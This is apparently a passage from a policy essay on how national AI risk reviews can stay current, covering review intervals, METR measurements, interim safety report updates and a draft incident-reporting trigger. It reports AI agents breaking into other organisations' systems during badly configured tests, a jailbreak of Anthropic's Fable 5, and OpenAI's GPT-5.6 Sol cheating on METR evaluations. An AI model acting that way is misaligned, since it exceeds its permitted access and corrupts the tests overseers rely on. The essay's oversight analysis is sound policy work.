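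A duty to report incidents might have helped too. At the end of July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. If the company had noticed the earliest case at the time and had been obliged to report it, a real example would have been available before the register was finished. These measures would have given ministers a plan to follow in July instead of one to start writing in the autumn, though they would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face.

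### What fixed dates are good for

Fixed dates make a review harder to put off. If a government instead had to revise its assessment whenever the evidence changed, as the July incident might suggest it should, officials would always have something more urgent to do. The UK's classified crisis plans, known as the "War Books", are an extreme case of delay. Officials last updated them in 2004, and the Cabinet Office said in July 2026 that they were being updated again. A statutory date would have made ministers explain the delay much earlier, though it would not have ensured that the plans were good.

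Voluntary measurement has similar gaps. METR says it sometimes skips models and cannot promise complete coverage, which is reasonable for a non-profit with limited staff. In August 2026 its tracker still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, one of the two models that had broken AISI's trend. If a government had a legal duty to cover all leading models by a set date, someone would notice if it left one out.

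Fixed dates also let readers compare one edition with the next, provided the measure stays the same. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, although neither model had changed. METR could separate the effect of the new tasks from real progress because it had retested 14 models. A national review should likewise retest two or three old models in every edition.

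Much of what a review examines changes more slowly than the models do. The government added a digital failure scenario to its register two years after the July 2024 IT outage that prompted it, and its next big home defence exercise is due in 2027. Public use of AI has spread faster than computers did, but unevenly. The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* cites at least 700 million weekly users worldwide, but rates below 10 per cent in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Use inside a laboratory can grow faster. OpenAI valued its median researcher's daily use of AI at $2,400 in October, 62 per cent more than in September.

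A law could therefore set a different interval for each part of the review. The intervals below are judgements, not figures from any statute.

| Part of the review | Why it changes | Possible interval |
|---|---|---|
| What models can do, and who can use them | New models, open-weight releases, ways around safeguards | Three months |
| What attackers could reach, and how well defences hold | Repairs, new equipment, staff | One year |
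| What the state could do in an emergency | New laws, exercises, reorganised departments | Two years |

If officials published an update every three months and took one month to prepare each one, capabilities on the faster trend would double before the next figures appeared. Officials would need to keep each update to a few pages to avoid spending most of the year writing.

### Updates between yearly reports

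The International AI Safety Report shows how interim updates work in practice. More than 100 experts contribute to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations support it, according to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The first edition appeared in January 2025. In October the report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and two of its other writers, Clare and Prunkl, explained that they were not waiting for the next edition because the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report" (*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*).

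The International AI Safety Report uses Key Updates to correct its most outdated parts without revising the whole report. The first update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), described how capabilities had improved since January and reassessed only the risks for which there was substantial new evidence. A second update, on risk management and technical safeguards, followed on 25 November (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025).

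The updates shortened the wait, but the first still came about nine months after the first report. Over that period, growth would be 4.8 times on the faster trend and 2.4 times on the slower one. The second update covered a new subject, so the two updates did not measure the same thing twice. A national review would need at least one short table that officials complete the same way every time.

A government might also find it harder to publish updates quickly. *First key update* (2025), a page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, notes that the international report makes no specific policy recommendations. Its findings can therefore be revised without asking a finance ministry whether it can afford the consequences. A national update that had to go through every department could take three months to reach anyone outside government, so the independent assessor should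 publish the capability update and ministers should respond afterwards.

Old editions also remain in use. The Standard's article shows that the 2026 edition was still reaching new readers in Kenya in September. They read that there was not yet enough data to tell whether AI had helped cyber attackers or defenders more, a judgement based on evidence from before the summer's break-ins. Every copy of a review should carry its evidence cut-off date and a link to the latest update.

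### Other ways to keep a review current

A standing panel can start work at once because its members already have their posts, clearances and working methods, but it isn't always fast. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and the panel's *Preliminary Report* came out in July 2026. A fuller report should follow in 2027, according to The Indian Express's *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. That panel has 40 members from around the world, who have to agree on a great deal. Five national experts required to publish a two-page note within a fortnight could be much quicker, though they would miss more.

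People who work inside a developer could notice changes even sooner. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's, but Mother Jones says this arrangement falls far short of the independence standards for bank examiners. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give the job to government examiners, on the model of the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks.

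ARI also wants developers to report every three months, and within four business days of any material change, on how far they have automated their own research. It borrows both deadlines from the rules for companies listed on American stock exchanges. The plan singles out automated research because that is the development most likely to outpace a fixed review cycle. Most of the reports would be confidential, so a national review could use them for its planning assumptions without publishing a company's figures.

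Officials need delegated power to change a definition without waiting for the legislature, because a model's result can change when the test does. If a statute had required a new assessment once any model exceeded three hours on METR's test, GPT-5 would have been below the threshold on METR's old tasks and above it on the new ones. Officials should be able to choose a replacement test and adjust the threshold to match. But a minister could raise a threshold just before an embarrassing model reaches it. Under ARI's plan, regulators could add a new kind of risk to the statute's list but never remove one. That protects the public from a careless minister, but over twenty years outdated requirements could accumulate and burden the review, as they did the Quadrennial Defense Review.

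ARI's plan also has a sunset clause that would end it after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The Government Accountability Office would examine each part before then. A trend that doubles every four months would double 27 times in nine years, growing by a factor of 134 million, which mainly shows how little anyone can say about 2035. Since Congress might fail to renew the law in time, it would be safer to put an early expiry date on the technical thresholds and make the duty to assess the risk permanent.

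None of these arrangements is fast enough for an emergency. The US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its release. Amazon had reportedly found the jailbreak, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic later asked for a shared framework for judging how serious a jailbreak is. A periodic review cannot make emergency decisions, but reviewers can write the criteria for them in advance. ARI would also have emergency orders lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them. Under that rule, the government would have had to go to court by 15 June to keep the Fable 5 restrictions, which lasted until 30 June.

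### A draft trigger and how it could fail

An off-cycle trigger for incidents like those of 2026 might read:

1. A developer must inform the independent assessor within four working days of having reason to believe that one of its AI agents has entered another organisation's computer system without permission.
2. The assessor must decide within ten working days whether the incident contradicts a planning assumption in the current review, and must publish the decision with reasons.
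3. If it does, ministers must publish a revised version of the affected part within 30 days of the decision.

If this rule had applied to OpenAI in July 2026, the company would have had to report by 24 July and the assessor to decide by 7 August. Ministers would have had to revise the review by 6 September, five weeks before Narayan's October statement.

The trigger depends on the developer noticing what its agents have done. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended, and Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins more than three months after the first one. An open-weight model may have no developer watching it. Victims should therefore have to report as well, although they may not know that the intruder was an AI agent. A trigger based on test results would have given more warning. In May, a model completed both of AISI's simulated attacks for the first time, and that result could have prompted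 a revision two months before the attack on Hugging Face. But a test-based trigger misses untested models, so the law should contain both kinds of trigger.

Companies and governments could also game the rule. A developer might avoid investigating a suspicious log so that it never has "reason to believe" anything. ARI's plan would reduce that temptation because it would punish false statements and missing records, but never a truthful disclosure alone. Ministers could write assumptions so vague that no incident contradicts them. The summer's incidents would not have contradicted "Developers take containment seriously", but they would have contradicted "no agent will leave a developer's test environment in the next year".

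A model can distort the result of a test-based trigger by cheating on the test. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had assessed, according to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The law should require testers to calculate the score twice, counting cheating once as success and once as failure, and the assessor's check should start if either score meets the trigger.

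False alarms become a problem as companies use more agents. Suppose the assessor receives 200 reports a year, of which five contradict an assumption. If the assessor recognises 90 per cent of those five but wrongly passes on 10 per cent of the other 195, ministers will have to make about 24 revisions a year, four out of five of them needless. Officials would soon start approving revisions without reading them. The assessor could limit the number of revisions by grouping similar incidents, and could publish how many earlier alarms had led to a real change in the review.

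The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the trigger leads to. A needless revision wastes a few weeks of officials' time. The order against Fable 5 cut off every user, although Anthropic said the jailbreak gave attackers no more help than other public models did. If that was right, millions of people may have lost a useful tool for over two weeks for little gain in safety. A trigger that suspends a model therefore needs much stronger evidence than one that only starts a reassessment.
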